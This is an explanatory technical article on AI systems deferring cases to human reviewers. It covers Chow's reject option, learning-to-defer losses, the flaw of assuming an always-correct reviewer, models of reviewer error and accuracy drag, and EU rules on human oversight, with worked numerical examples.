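# Modelling human reviewer error in AI deferral and in the evaluation of human-AI teams

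## How deferral to a human works and how it is scored

In deferral, an AI system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag give the example of content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Because either the software or a person decides each case, the system's performance depends on both. Yet much of the research has treated the person's performance as fixed, and some has assumed that the person is always right.

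*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes deferral in online card payments. A model processes most of the thousands of purchases made each day, and human fraud analysts review a small fraction, perhaps 5%, that are hardest for the model to classify. If a shop handles 10,000 purchases in a day, the model accepts or blocks 9,500 and the other 500 wait for an analyst.

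The AI has two parts. The *classifier* labels each case, here as "genuine" or "fraudulent". The *deferral rule*, which many papers call the rejector, determines whether that label stands or the case goes to a person. The share of cases that the AI decides alone is the *coverage*, which is 95% in the shop. The 500 purchases sent to the analysts are the *deferred set*. The analyst is the *reviewer*, though most of the technical literature uses "expert".

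In an approval system, the AI proposes an answer or action and a reviewer accepts or rejects it, so the reviewer sees the proposal before forming their own view. In pure deferral, the reviewer judges the case without the classifier's answer. This difference affects the errors people make. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, cite earlier studies in which people relied too much on AI advice when it was wrong, and give this as a reason to prefer deferral. Real systems often mix approval and deferral. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts usually see the model's score as one piece of evidence about the purchase they are reviewing.

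### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read print. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out an optimal design for a device that recognises printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on cheques (the paper is reprinted in Agrawala's 1977 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). A read head turned each character into an electrical signal. Worn print and noise in the device distorted the signal, and the machine then had to name a character or reject it as ambiguous. Chow gave each outcome a penalty, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and looked for the design with the lowest average penalty.

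Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), has the solution in the form that people still use. From the signal, work out the probability of each possible character. Accept the most probable one if its probability is at least $1-t$, and reject otherwise. The threshold $t$ comes from the costs:

$$t=\frac{\text{cost of a rejection}-\text{cost of a correct reading}}{\text{cost of a misreading}-\text{cost of a correct reading}}$$

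If the loss is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a misreading and 0.1 for a rejection, then $t=0.1$ and the machine rejects every character for which its confidence is below 90%.

Rejected characters need manual handling, and the machine would have read some of them correctly. Chow proved that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections is $-t$ at every threshold $t$. Lowering the threshold slightly from $t=0.1$, so that 100 more characters are rejected, prevents about 10 errors but also sends about 90 characters that the machine would have read correctly to manual handling. As the threshold falls and the remaining errors become rarer, each extra rejection prevents fewer errors on average.

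All of this work represents the human only as a cost. Chow wrote that a rejected character goes to "rescan or manual inspection", but the mathematics has no term for whether the inspector reads it correctly.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a model can "pass" a case to an outside decision-maker and then incurs that decision-maker's loss on the case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting a form without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting this form, the patient does better with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should pass more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker has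 the same loss on every case, as a reviewer who never errs would.

### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag gave the problem the form that most later papers start from. Their score for a classifier $h$ combined with a deferral rule $r$ is the *0-1 loss*, so called because a right final answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\Big]$$

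Here $x$ is the information the AI has about a case and $y$ is the correct answer. The classifier's answer is $h(x)$ and the reviewer's is $m$. The rule $r(x)$ equals 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it defers. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases.

Only one term of the sum can count for any single case. The first term counts the classifier's error if the AI keeps the purchase, and the second counts the analyst's error if the AI defers it. The classifier's errors on deferred purchases therefore don't affect the score, nor do the analyst's errors on kept ones. The average is the share of all cases that end with a wrong answer. A missed fraud counts as much as a blocked honest customer, though Mozannar and Sontag also allow unequal weights and a separate penalty $c(x)$ for the reviewer's time.

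The best rule follows by comparing two chances of error on the same case. If the AI keeps the case, the best it can do is name the most probable answer, and it is then right with probability $\max_{y}P(Y=y\mid X=x)$. If it defers, the answer is right with probability $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$, the reviewer's chance of being correct on a case that looks like this one. So the optimal rule $r^*$ defers exactly when

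$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)\;\geq\;\max_{y}P(Y=y\mid X=x)$$

If we charge $c(x)$ for the reviewer's time, we subtract it from the left-hand side. The reviewer may also know things the AI does not, such as what the customer said on the phone, and so can outperform even the best classifier that uses only $x$.

Chow's rule has the same right-hand side but compares it with a fixed threshold. Some invented numbers for the shop show the effect of this difference. Each row represents a quarter of the purchases.

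| Kind of purchase | Classifier right | Analyst right | Fixed bar of 90% | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat grocery order | 99% | 97% | keep | keep |
| New phone sent to a new address | 70% | 90% | defer | defer |
| Gift cards bought at night | 75% | 60% | defer | keep |
| Large order from an old business customer | 92% | 99% | keep | defer |

The two rules disagree on the last two rows. The classifier is unsure about gift cards, but the analyst is even less accurate on them, so deferring them adds errors. The classifier is fairly sure about the business customer, but the analyst can call the firm and be nearly certain, so deferring that case should reduce errors.

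Finding a good $h$ and $r$ from data is also hard, because the 0-1 loss jumps between values and ordinary training methods need a smooth target. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first smooth substitute that works for any number of classes and is *consistent*, meaning that its exact minimum gives the same decisions as the optimal rule. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training case, a higher score for the correct answer lowers the loss, and so does a higher score for "defer" if the reviewer got that case right. At the minimum, each real answer's share of the total score is proportional to its probability, and the share for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the reviewer's chance of being right. Choosing the option with the largest share is then the optimal rule.

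Consistency made a practical difference. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag found that their version of the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues learned never to defer. Others have since extended the method. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists versions for several experts and for regression, where the answer is a number.

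Applying the deferral rule still requires knowing $P(M=Y\mid X=x)$. The classifier produces a confidence score for its own chance of being correct, though the score is often off. The reviewer usually answers each case only once and gives no probability, and a single correct answer does not show whether the analyst would be right on nine in ten such purchases or six in ten. Someone therefore has to supply a *reviewer error model*, an explicit rule that gives the chance of error on a case under stated conditions. The training loss of Mozannar and Sontag estimates one implicitly from past decisions, which requires cases where both the reviewer's answer and the correct answer are on record.

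Such records are scarce for the cases where they are needed. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review only the purchases about which the model was least confident, so their record reveals little about how they would do on the rest. Another weakness is that most deferral systems treat the reviewer's reliability as constant, although fatigue and other factors change it over time, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

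### Scoring the AI's share and scoring the team

Accuracy can mean two different numbers in this field. *Conditional accuracy* is accuracy on only the cases the AI kept. Papers on selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, call it selective accuracy and call the error rate on those cases selective risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both risk and coverage for such a classifier, and treats the curve of risk against coverage as its full performance profile. Measuring risk or accuracy together with coverage is still the usual way to score a system that can abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the curve of accuracy against coverage, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning with the option to abstain, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

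*Team accuracy* is accuracy over all cases, whoever decided them. It equals one minus the 0-1 loss, and sorting the cases by who decided them links it to conditional accuracy:

$$\text{team accuracy}=\text{coverage}\times\text{accuracy on kept cases}+(1-\text{coverage})\times\text{reviewer accuracy on deferred cases}$$

Everything an abstention benchmark measures is in the first product. The last factor has to come either from people who actually decide the deferred cases or from a reviewer error model.

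In the invented shop, choosing between the table's two rules by coverage and conditional accuracy would favour the one with lower team accuracy. Both rules keep half the purchases. The fixed bar keeps the grocery orders and the business customer, so its conditional accuracy is 95.5%, compared with 87% for the optimal rule, which keeps the difficult gift cards. But the analyst is right on 75% of the purchases the fixed bar defers and 94.5% of those the optimal rule defers. The identity therefore gives a team accuracy of 85.25% for the fixed bar and 90.75% for the optimal rule.

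On the same figures, the classifier alone is 84% accurate and the analyst alone 86.5%, so the shop with the fixed bar would do better to send every case to the analyst, if there were enough analyst hours. A team is more accurate than its classifier only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier *on the deferred cases*, and more accurate than its reviewer only if the classifier is more accurate than the reviewer *on the kept cases*. Both conditions can be true at once. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tests a deferral method that needs no special training. For two variants of the method, it shows that the team's accuracy is close to the model's with little deferral, approaches the best expert's with heavy deferral, and is higher than either for a range of settings in between.

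An experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows the size of the last factor. They ran three methods on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated reviewer, who answers by drawing at random from the labels that about fifty crowd workers had given each image. They report coverage, conditional accuracy and team accuracy, and the identity gives the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred images. The last column is approximate because the published figures are averages over ten random splits of the data.

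| Method | Coverage | Accuracy on kept images | Team accuracy | Implied reviewer accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their loss, with missing reviewer answers filled in by a model | 51.67% | 99.2% | 96.29% | about 93.2% |
| Their loss, trained in two steps | 60.81% | 98.11% | 96.03% | about 92.8% |
| Separate confidence estimates for classifier and reviewer | 79.48% | 96.09% | 95.09% | about 91.2% |

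This reviewer is right on 95.22% of all images. The reviewer's accuracy on deferred images is lower for every method, and lowest for the method that defers the fewest, which suggests that images hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. Using the overall 95.22% as the last factor in the identity would give the first method a team accuracy of about 97.3%, a full point more than it achieved. That error is large compared with the differences in team accuracy between the three methods, which are at most 1.2 points.

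## What changes when the reviewer is assumed to be always right

The reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases is the hardest term in the team-accuracy identity to measure, and the easiest way to handle it is to assume it is 100%. A reviewer who never errs, and who usually also answers immediately, is an *oracle reviewer*. This assumption is common in recent work on systems built from large language models, partly because it means researchers don't have to recruit reviewers. It also makes every system that defers look better than it would with real people, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

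### Where the assumption enters

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) explicitly assume that a human expert can "instantly and perfectly answer each query". They study reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Long working often goes with a wrong answer, so their system passes a question to the expert when the working runs past a set length. They score the system by its conditional accuracy at deferral rates from 0% to 20%, averaged into one number called the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). This score does not include the expert's answers. Zellinger and Thomson name the modelling of human error as future work.

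People assume the reviewer is always right when they read conditional accuracy as the accuracy of the human and the AI together, for instance when they claim that deferring to a human cuts a model's error rate from 3% to under 1%. Conditional accuracy itself requires no assumption about people.

The assumption can also sit in the price of a deferral. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a chain for school science and medical exam questions. A small language model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one lacks confidence, and a human expert gets the question if the models are still too uncertain. Their measure of risk adds up the chance that a model answers wrongly, the computing cost, and a flat charge for each question that goes to the expert. In their experiments the charge is 0.1, on a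 scale where a wrong answer costs 1. There is no term for a wrong answer from the expert. They also assume that the system receives the correct answer after every such question, and they use those answers to adjust its thresholds, though they list noisy human feedback among the limitations. (The formula they print for training the thresholds doesn't match this definition. It counts a deferred question as a full error plus the 0.1, so no system could gain by deferring. That is probably a slip.)

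A constant penalty for deferring can represent more than the expert's time. Madras and colleagues identified it as the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example. So the 0.1 could represent a perfect expert with a time penalty of 0.1, or an expert with no time penalty and a 10% chance of error on every question, but not an expert who finds some questions harder than others.

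In other work the expert is right by definition. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar chain to answer technical questions about telecoms networks. It counts an error when the final answer differs from the expert's judgement, so a question sent to the expert can never produce one. It then chooses thresholds that keep the rate of disagreement below a set limit with high probability. This guarantees only agreement with experts. If the limit is 5% and the experts are themselves wrong on 10% of all questions, as many as 15% of the final answers could be wrong.

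Zellinger and Thomson cite Strong, Men and Noble's *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) as another example of the oracle approach, but this is true only of its deferral score. Strong and colleagues had a language model read radiologists' reports on spinal scans and pick out signs of narrowing around the nerves. They scored deferral with the AUARC, which includes no reviewer. But they also measured the accuracy of fallible reviewers in a pilot study. Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, who did not specialise in spinal disorders, judged the 30 reports on which the model was least certain, about 5% of the test set. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its written reasons for and against and could change their minds. Every participant's accuracy rose with this guidance.

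Classic learning to defer allows for human error, so assuming that the reviewer is always right simplifies the original theory. Madras and colleagues wrote that the decision-maker "may be flawed", and tested their method with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one heavily biased, and one so inconsistent that its overall accuracy was below the model's. Mozannar and Sontag want the model to adapt to whichever expert it works with, and Mou and colleagues describe the standard setting as one with a "fallible expert".

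### What the reviewer has to beat

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong. A deferral rule then sends the 100 cases the AI is least sure of to a reviewer. Those 100 contain 35 of the errors, and the 900 the AI keeps contain the other 25. The numbers are invented, but under a good rule the deferred tenth of cases typically contains more than half of the errors.

| Reviewer's error rate on the 100 deferred cases | Reviewer's errors | Errors left in all 1,000 | Team accuracy |
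|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (oracle) | 0 | 25 | 97.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 35 | 96.5% |
| 30% | 30 | 55 | 94.5% |
| 35% | 35 | 60 | 94.0% |
| 40% | 40 | 65 | 93.5% |

If the reviewer is wrong on 40% of the deferred cases, the team makes more errors than the 60 the AI makes alone. Conditional accuracy is 97.2% (875 of 900) in every row.

The break-even point is at 35%, and this follows from the team-accuracy identity, rewritten in terms of errors. Let $c$ be the coverage, $e_K$ the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps, $e_D$ its error rate on the cases it defers (the errors it would have made there), and $h$ the reviewer's error rate on those same deferred cases. Then

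$$\text{error of the AI alone}=c\,e_K+(1-c)\,e_D$$

$$\text{error of the team}=c\,e_K+(1-c)\,h$$

The kept cases contribute the same amount to both lines. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$\text{errors removed by deferring}=(1-c)\,(e_D-h)$$

This is positive only if $h<e_D$, so, as in the shop, **the reviewer must err less often than the AI on the same cases.** With the numbers above, $e_D$ is 35 out of 100.

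The rule doesn't depend on the overall accuracy of the reviewer or the AI. A reviewer who is wrong on 20% of all cases is much less accurate than an AI that is wrong on 6%, but would still cut the 60 errors to 45 if the 20% also held on the deferred cases. A reviewer who is right on 95% of all cases could still add errors if accuracy drag (people and the AI finding the same cases hard) pushed their error rate on the deferred cases above 35%.

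In the pilot study by Strong and colleagues, the participants and the model judged the same 30 reports, so their accuracy can be compared directly. With guidance, the average participant was more accurate than the model, at least on those reports. This comparison is better evidence than the AUARC of whether deferral was worthwhile.

### The bar on hard mathematics questions

Most papers that score only the AI don't publish $e_D$, but it can be recovered from what they do publish. If $E$ is the model's error rate on all cases, the first equation above rearranges to

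$$e_D=\frac{E-c\,e_K}{1-c}$$

Zellinger and Thomson tested their system on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B, one of three reasoning models they used, got 2.8% of them wrong. When it deferred the 7.5% of questions with the longest working, its error rate on the rest was about 1%. Zellinger and Thomson do not give Qwen3's error rate on the deferred questions, but their figures imply it:

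$$e_D=\frac{2.8\%-0.925\times 1\%}{0.075}=25\%$$

Qwen3 got 14 questions wrong. About 38 questions went to the expert, and the remaining 462 or so contained four or five of the errors, so the other nine or ten were among the 38. If the expert had got more than a quarter of those 38 wrong, the system would have done worse than Qwen3 on its own.

This figure is rough. The paper's conclusion gives the error rate after deferring as 0.5% instead of 1%, which would put the bar at about 31%. The two rates differ by two or three questions, so the data can't place the bar more precisely than between a quarter and a third.

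An expert whose error rate is only just below 25% adds almost nothing, and the improvement that Zellinger and Thomson report needs a far better one. If the expert is wrong on 10% of the deferred questions, the error rate over all 500 is about 1.7%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3 alone and 0.9% with an oracle. At 12%, the expert makes as many errors as Qwen3 makes on all the questions it keeps. To bring the whole system down to the 1% error rate that Qwen3 achieves on those questions, the expert could be wrong on no more than 1% of the deferred ones, which Qwen3 finds hardest.

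OpenAI's o3, another model in the study, was wrong on 3.8% of the questions, and deferring the ones with the longest reasoning did not improve its accuracy on the rest. The deferred questions must then have been no harder for o3 than the others, so deferral would reduce errors only if the expert were wrong on fewer than about 4% of them. This is a much stricter requirement than for Qwen3, though o3's overall error rate is only one percentage point higher. The expert can make more errors and still improve on the AI's answers when the deferral rule is better at finding the AI's errors.

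For DeepSeek R1, which got 5.8% of all questions wrong, how accurate the expert must be for deferral to reduce errors depends on how much the system defers. Its error rate on the questions it kept fell to about 4% when it deferred 7.5% of them and to about 3% when it deferred 20%. By the same calculation, it was wrong on roughly 28% of the deferred questions in the first case and 17% in the second. It was wrong on about 10% of the extra questions deferred only in the second case. An expert who errs on 15% of questions would therefore do better than DeepSeek on the deferred 20% as a whole, but raising deferral from 7.5% to 20% would, on average, have added errors.

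### Why a perfect reviewer favours deferring more

With an oracle, $h$ is zero and the gain from deferring a case is the AI's chance of being wrong on it. That can't be negative, so if review costs nothing, the best policy is to defer everything. With a real reviewer, the gain is the AI's chance of error minus the reviewer's, so deferral helps only on cases where the AI is more likely than the reviewer to be wrong.

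In an invented example, the AI has 25 errors left, and 10 of them are among the next 100 cases it is least certain about. If the reviewer is assumed to be always right, sending those 100 cases for review leaves 15 errors. If the reviewer is wrong on 20% of the cases they receive, whichever cases those are, the reviewer makes about 20 errors on the 100 cases, and the total rises to about 35.

| Cases deferred | Conditional accuracy | Errors left, oracle reviewer | Errors left, reviewer wrong on 20% |
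|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 97.2% | 25 | 45 |
| 200 | 98.1% | 15 | 55 |
| 1,000 | none kept | 0 | 200 |

The real team makes the fewest errors with 100 deferrals. A developer who relied on conditional accuracy or the oracle column would prefer 200 deferrals to 100, and would end up with ten more errors and pay for twice as much review. The oracle column is lowest at 1,000 deferrals, where the real team makes 200 errors.

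A penalty for using the reviewer's time limits excess deferral but does not eliminate it. If each error counts as 1 and each deferral adds a penalty of 0.1, a system that assumes the reviewer is always right will defer any case on which the AI's chance of error is above 10%. If the reviewer is wrong on 20% of cases, the right threshold is 30%. The assumption lowers the threshold by the reviewer's error rate, so the system defers cases between 10% and 30% even though the expected reduction in errors is smaller than the penalty.

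The same assumption can change which system looks better, because a weak model that defers a lot gets the most help from a perfect reviewer. The second system in *Fail Fast, or Ask* puts a faster model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama is wrong on 30.6% of the questions. It answers those it is confident about, passes others to the reasoning model and sends those it is least sure of straight to the human. Zellinger and Thomson report that when Llama handles half of the questions and the system defers 15% to 20% of them to the human, the error rate on the remaining questions is lower than that of the reasoning model alone, and waits are shorter.

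But the two error rates cover different sets of questions, since the reasoning model alone had to answer everything. Where the two rates are equal, the new system matches the reasoning model overall only if the human's error rate on the deferred questions is no higher than the reasoning model's on all questions, which is 2.8% for Qwen3. If 15% of questions were deferred and the human got 10% of those wrong, the new system's error rate would be about 3.9%, well above that of Qwen3 alone. The shorter waits also depend on the assumption, because they count the human's answer as instant.

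### What can be said for it

One good reason to leave the human out of a score is that it isolates the part the developer controls. Two hospitals could run the same model with very different doctors, and a team accuracy measured at one would not carry over to the other. Conditional accuracy needs only the model and an answer key, so anyone can reproduce it. Zellinger and Thomson were also right to score only the kept questions. If they had counted every deferred question as correct, accuracy would have risen as more questions were deferred, even if those questions were picked at random.

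The oracle score is also an upper bound on the team's performance. In the 1,000-case example, no reviewer can bring the total below 25 errors unless the set of cases the AI keeps changes. If an application allows at most 10 errors, the developer can therefore reject the deferral rule without recruiting any reviewers. How loose the bound is depends on $(1-c)\,h$, the reviewer's contribution to the overall error rate. When a system defers 1% of its cases to people who are wrong on 5% of them, that contribution is 0.05 percentage points, which is too small to be worth modelling for most purposes. At 10% deferral and 20% reviewer error, it is 2 percentage points, more than most of the improvements that papers in this field report.

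Zellinger and Thomson suggest, for practical reasons, adapting the human to the model. Learning to defer, as they describe it, adapts the AI to the human, which seems impractical for someone who rents a trillion-parameter model through an interface and can't retrain it. In mathematics, their approach would mean choosing experts by how well they do on questions that are difficult for the model. The screening test would leave out easy questions, because able mathematicians may do badly on routine problems that bore them.

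Choosing the right reviewers is sensible because it lowers $h$ where it matters, but it doesn't justify leaving $h$ out. Learning to defer doesn't always require retraining the model. Madras and colleagues describe a simple version that fits two thresholds to an existing classifier's output and sends scores between them to the human. Someone with access only to an interface could do much the same with any measure of confidence, including the length of the model's working. They would need to estimate how often their reviewers are wrong at each level of the model's confidence. That estimate would miss cases where the reviewer is weak for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as the melanoma that neither the model nor the doctor recognises well, but it would still be better than assuming $h$ is zero.

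### Laws that count on the reviewer

Lawmakers also rely on human review, often with little evidence of how well reviewers perform. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The article does not set a maximum error rate for reviewers. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions allowed for policing and border control. If each of them wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But two people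 comparing the same similar faces would probably make some of the same mistakes, so more than 1% would get through.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), giving the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

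In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that most such rules wrongly assume people can provide the oversight they require. He examined 41 policies from around the world, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He found that the great majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy requires. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green worries that such rules make a faulty algorithm acceptable on paper and shift the blame to whoever signed off its output.

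Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees the same risk in new US state and federal rules, and warns against confusing "human presence with human judgment". Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, and then win public approval. For a system that defers cases, that evidence would include a comparison of the reviewers' and the algorithm's error rates on the cases the reviewers will receive.

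## Reviewer errors that depend on the case

Developers need a reviewer error model to make that comparison before a system goes live. Such models range from a single number to a formula with a weight for every feature of the case. The models below are all static, so they leave out fatigue and give the same case the same chance of error at any hour.

### From one error rate to a formula

The simplest model gives the reviewer one error rate, $h$, on every case. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study on environmental data, builds a deferral rule on it. In the card-payment shop, suppose the AI puts the chance that a purchase is fraudulent at $p$. If the reviewer errs, the error is a missed fraud with probability $p$ and a false alarm otherwise, so the expected cost of deferring is

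$$C_{\text{defer}}=c_{\text{time}}+h\,\big[\,p\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}\,\big]$$

The system defers when the expected cost of deferring is less than the expected cost of the AI's best answer. The study also tested the break-even rule, which predicted that deferral would become beneficial at a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%. In the measurements, this happened between 90% and 95%.

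A few hundred decisions with known answers are enough to estimate a reviewer's overall error rate to within about five percentage points. But a single rate assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, so a deferral rule based on it can't avoid sending gift-card cases to an analyst who judges them badly.

A *confusion matrix* has a separate rate for each combination of true class and answer. An invented fraud analyst might have this one:

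| | Analyst answers "genuine" | Analyst answers "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine purchase | 90% | 10% |
| Fraudulent purchase | 30% | 70% |

The analyst's accuracy now depends on the mix of purchases. If 1% are fraudulent, the analyst is right on 89.8% of them. If a deferral rule picks out a set in which half are fraudulent, the same analyst is right on only 80%. The error rate has almost doubled, though the matrix is the same. (Real reviewers may also change their habits when the mix changes, which a fixed matrix leaves out.)

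Estimating separate error rates for each class can be worthwhile. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, and combined each person's answer with that of a neural network. Correcting for the mistakes that people and networks typically made on each category raised the accuracy of the combined answer from 92.7% to 93.3% on the least distorted images, and from 72.2% to 74.8% on the most distorted. Asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high helped about as much.

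Many experiments use an extreme matrix, in which the reviewer is an expert on some classes only. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who is always right on some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guesses at random on the others. With five known classes, this reviewer is right 55% of the time. If $a_y$ is the reviewer's accuracy on class $y$, the chance of a right answer on a particular case is

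$$P(M=Y\mid X=x)=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid X=x)\,a_y$$

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 50% each to "cat" and "dog". A reviewer who recognises every cat but guesses on dogs, with a 10% chance of being right, has an accuracy of $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.1=55\%$, barely better than the classifier's 50%. A reviewer who knows both classes is always right. Expertise in a class therefore helps most when the reviewer also knows the classes that the AI confuses with it.

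The sum is valid only if, within a class, the reviewer errs equally often on easy and hard cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider simulated reviewers of this kind too simple, because people's errors probably depend on how difficult the task is. Their own reviewers have error rates that vary with the features of the case:

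$$P(\text{false alarm}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_0-\alpha\,s(x)\big),\qquad P(\text{miss}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_1+\alpha\,s(x)\big)$$

$$s(x)=\frac{w\cdot x+w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w\cdot w+w_M^2}}$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The case's features $x$ are on a common scale, $M(x)$ is its AI score, and the weights $w$ and $w_M$ set how strongly each one affects this reviewer's judgement. A high $s(x)$ means the case looks innocent to the reviewer. The constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the base error rates, and $\alpha$ controls how much the features matter.

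With $\alpha=0$ the formula reduces to a confusion matrix. If the analyst above, with base rates of 10% and 30%, has $\alpha=1$, the false-alarm rate falls to about 4% and the miss rate rises to 54% for a purchase with $s=1$. For one with $s=-1$, the rates are 23% and 14%. So the formula can describe an analyst who overlooks frauds that resemble ordinary shopping. It can't describe a purchase that raises both error rates, such as one with half its records missing, because whatever raises one rate lowers the other. Fitting it also takes far more data than fitting a confusion matrix, because each reviewer has a weight for every feature.

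### Accuracy drag

Accuracy drag, as Zellinger and Thomson call it, raises the reviewer's error rate on the deferred set above their average. The average may give little warning, because it is mostly an average over cases that the reviewer will never see. If $c$ is the coverage, and $h_K$ and $h_D$ are the reviewer's error rates on the kept and deferred cases, the average is

$$\bar h=c\,h_K+(1-c)\,h_D$$

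When a system defers 1% of its cases, the reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases, $h_D$, has a weight of only 0.01 in their overall accuracy. A reviewer who is right on 96.1% of all cases could therefore be right on 97% of the cases that weren't deferred and wrong on every deferred one.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on deciding whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the images and the AI on 97.2%. The researchers set the AI to defer about 1% of the images, and it was right on only 57.7% of those. They then recruited 198 people online to judge 80 of the deferred images. Without any information about the AI, these participants were right on 58.4%.

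Part of the gap between 96.1% and 58.4% may arise because the participants were not the original volunteers. A comparison within the experiment avoids this problem. Participants who had not seen the AI's answer were 66.3% accurate on images the AI had classified correctly and 50.5% accurate, about chance, on images it had misclassified. The researchers had balanced both sets of images to contain as many animals as empty scenes, so any confusion matrix would predict the same accuracy on each. The 16-point difference must therefore come from something that varies within the classes, such as distance or camouflage.

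The AI was also wrong on half of the sample, compared with 42% of the real deferred set. Reweighting the two accuracies to the real proportions gives about 60%, two points above the AI's accuracy. With 1% of images deferred, review would then add about 0.02 percentage points to team accuracy. A developer who assumed the volunteers' 96.1% accuracy would have expected a gain of 0.38 points.

How much drag matters depends on how many errors the reviewer and the AI share. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 60 wrong and defers 100, including 35 of its errors. In every row below, the reviewer is wrong on 10% of all 1,000 cases, and only the overlap with the AI's errors changes. The reviewer's chance of error on a case depends only on whether the AI is wrong on it.

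| Cases both get wrong | Correlation of errors | Reviewer's errors on the 100 deferred | Errors left in all 1,000 | Errors left if each case went to whoever is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 7 | 32 | 0 |
| 6 (expected by chance) | 0 | 10 | 35 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| 54 | 0.67 | 35 | 60 | 54 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 38 | 63 | 60 |

When the reviewer's errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, deferral cuts the AI's 60 errors to 35. At a correlation of 0.67, deferral no longer reduces errors, although the reviewer's average error rate is still 10%. In the last row, the reviewer fails wherever the AI does, so deferral only adds errors on cases that the AI had right. The final column gives the limit for any deferral rule, because deferral cannot correct a case that both the AI and the reviewer get wrong.

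### When a team can beat both of its members

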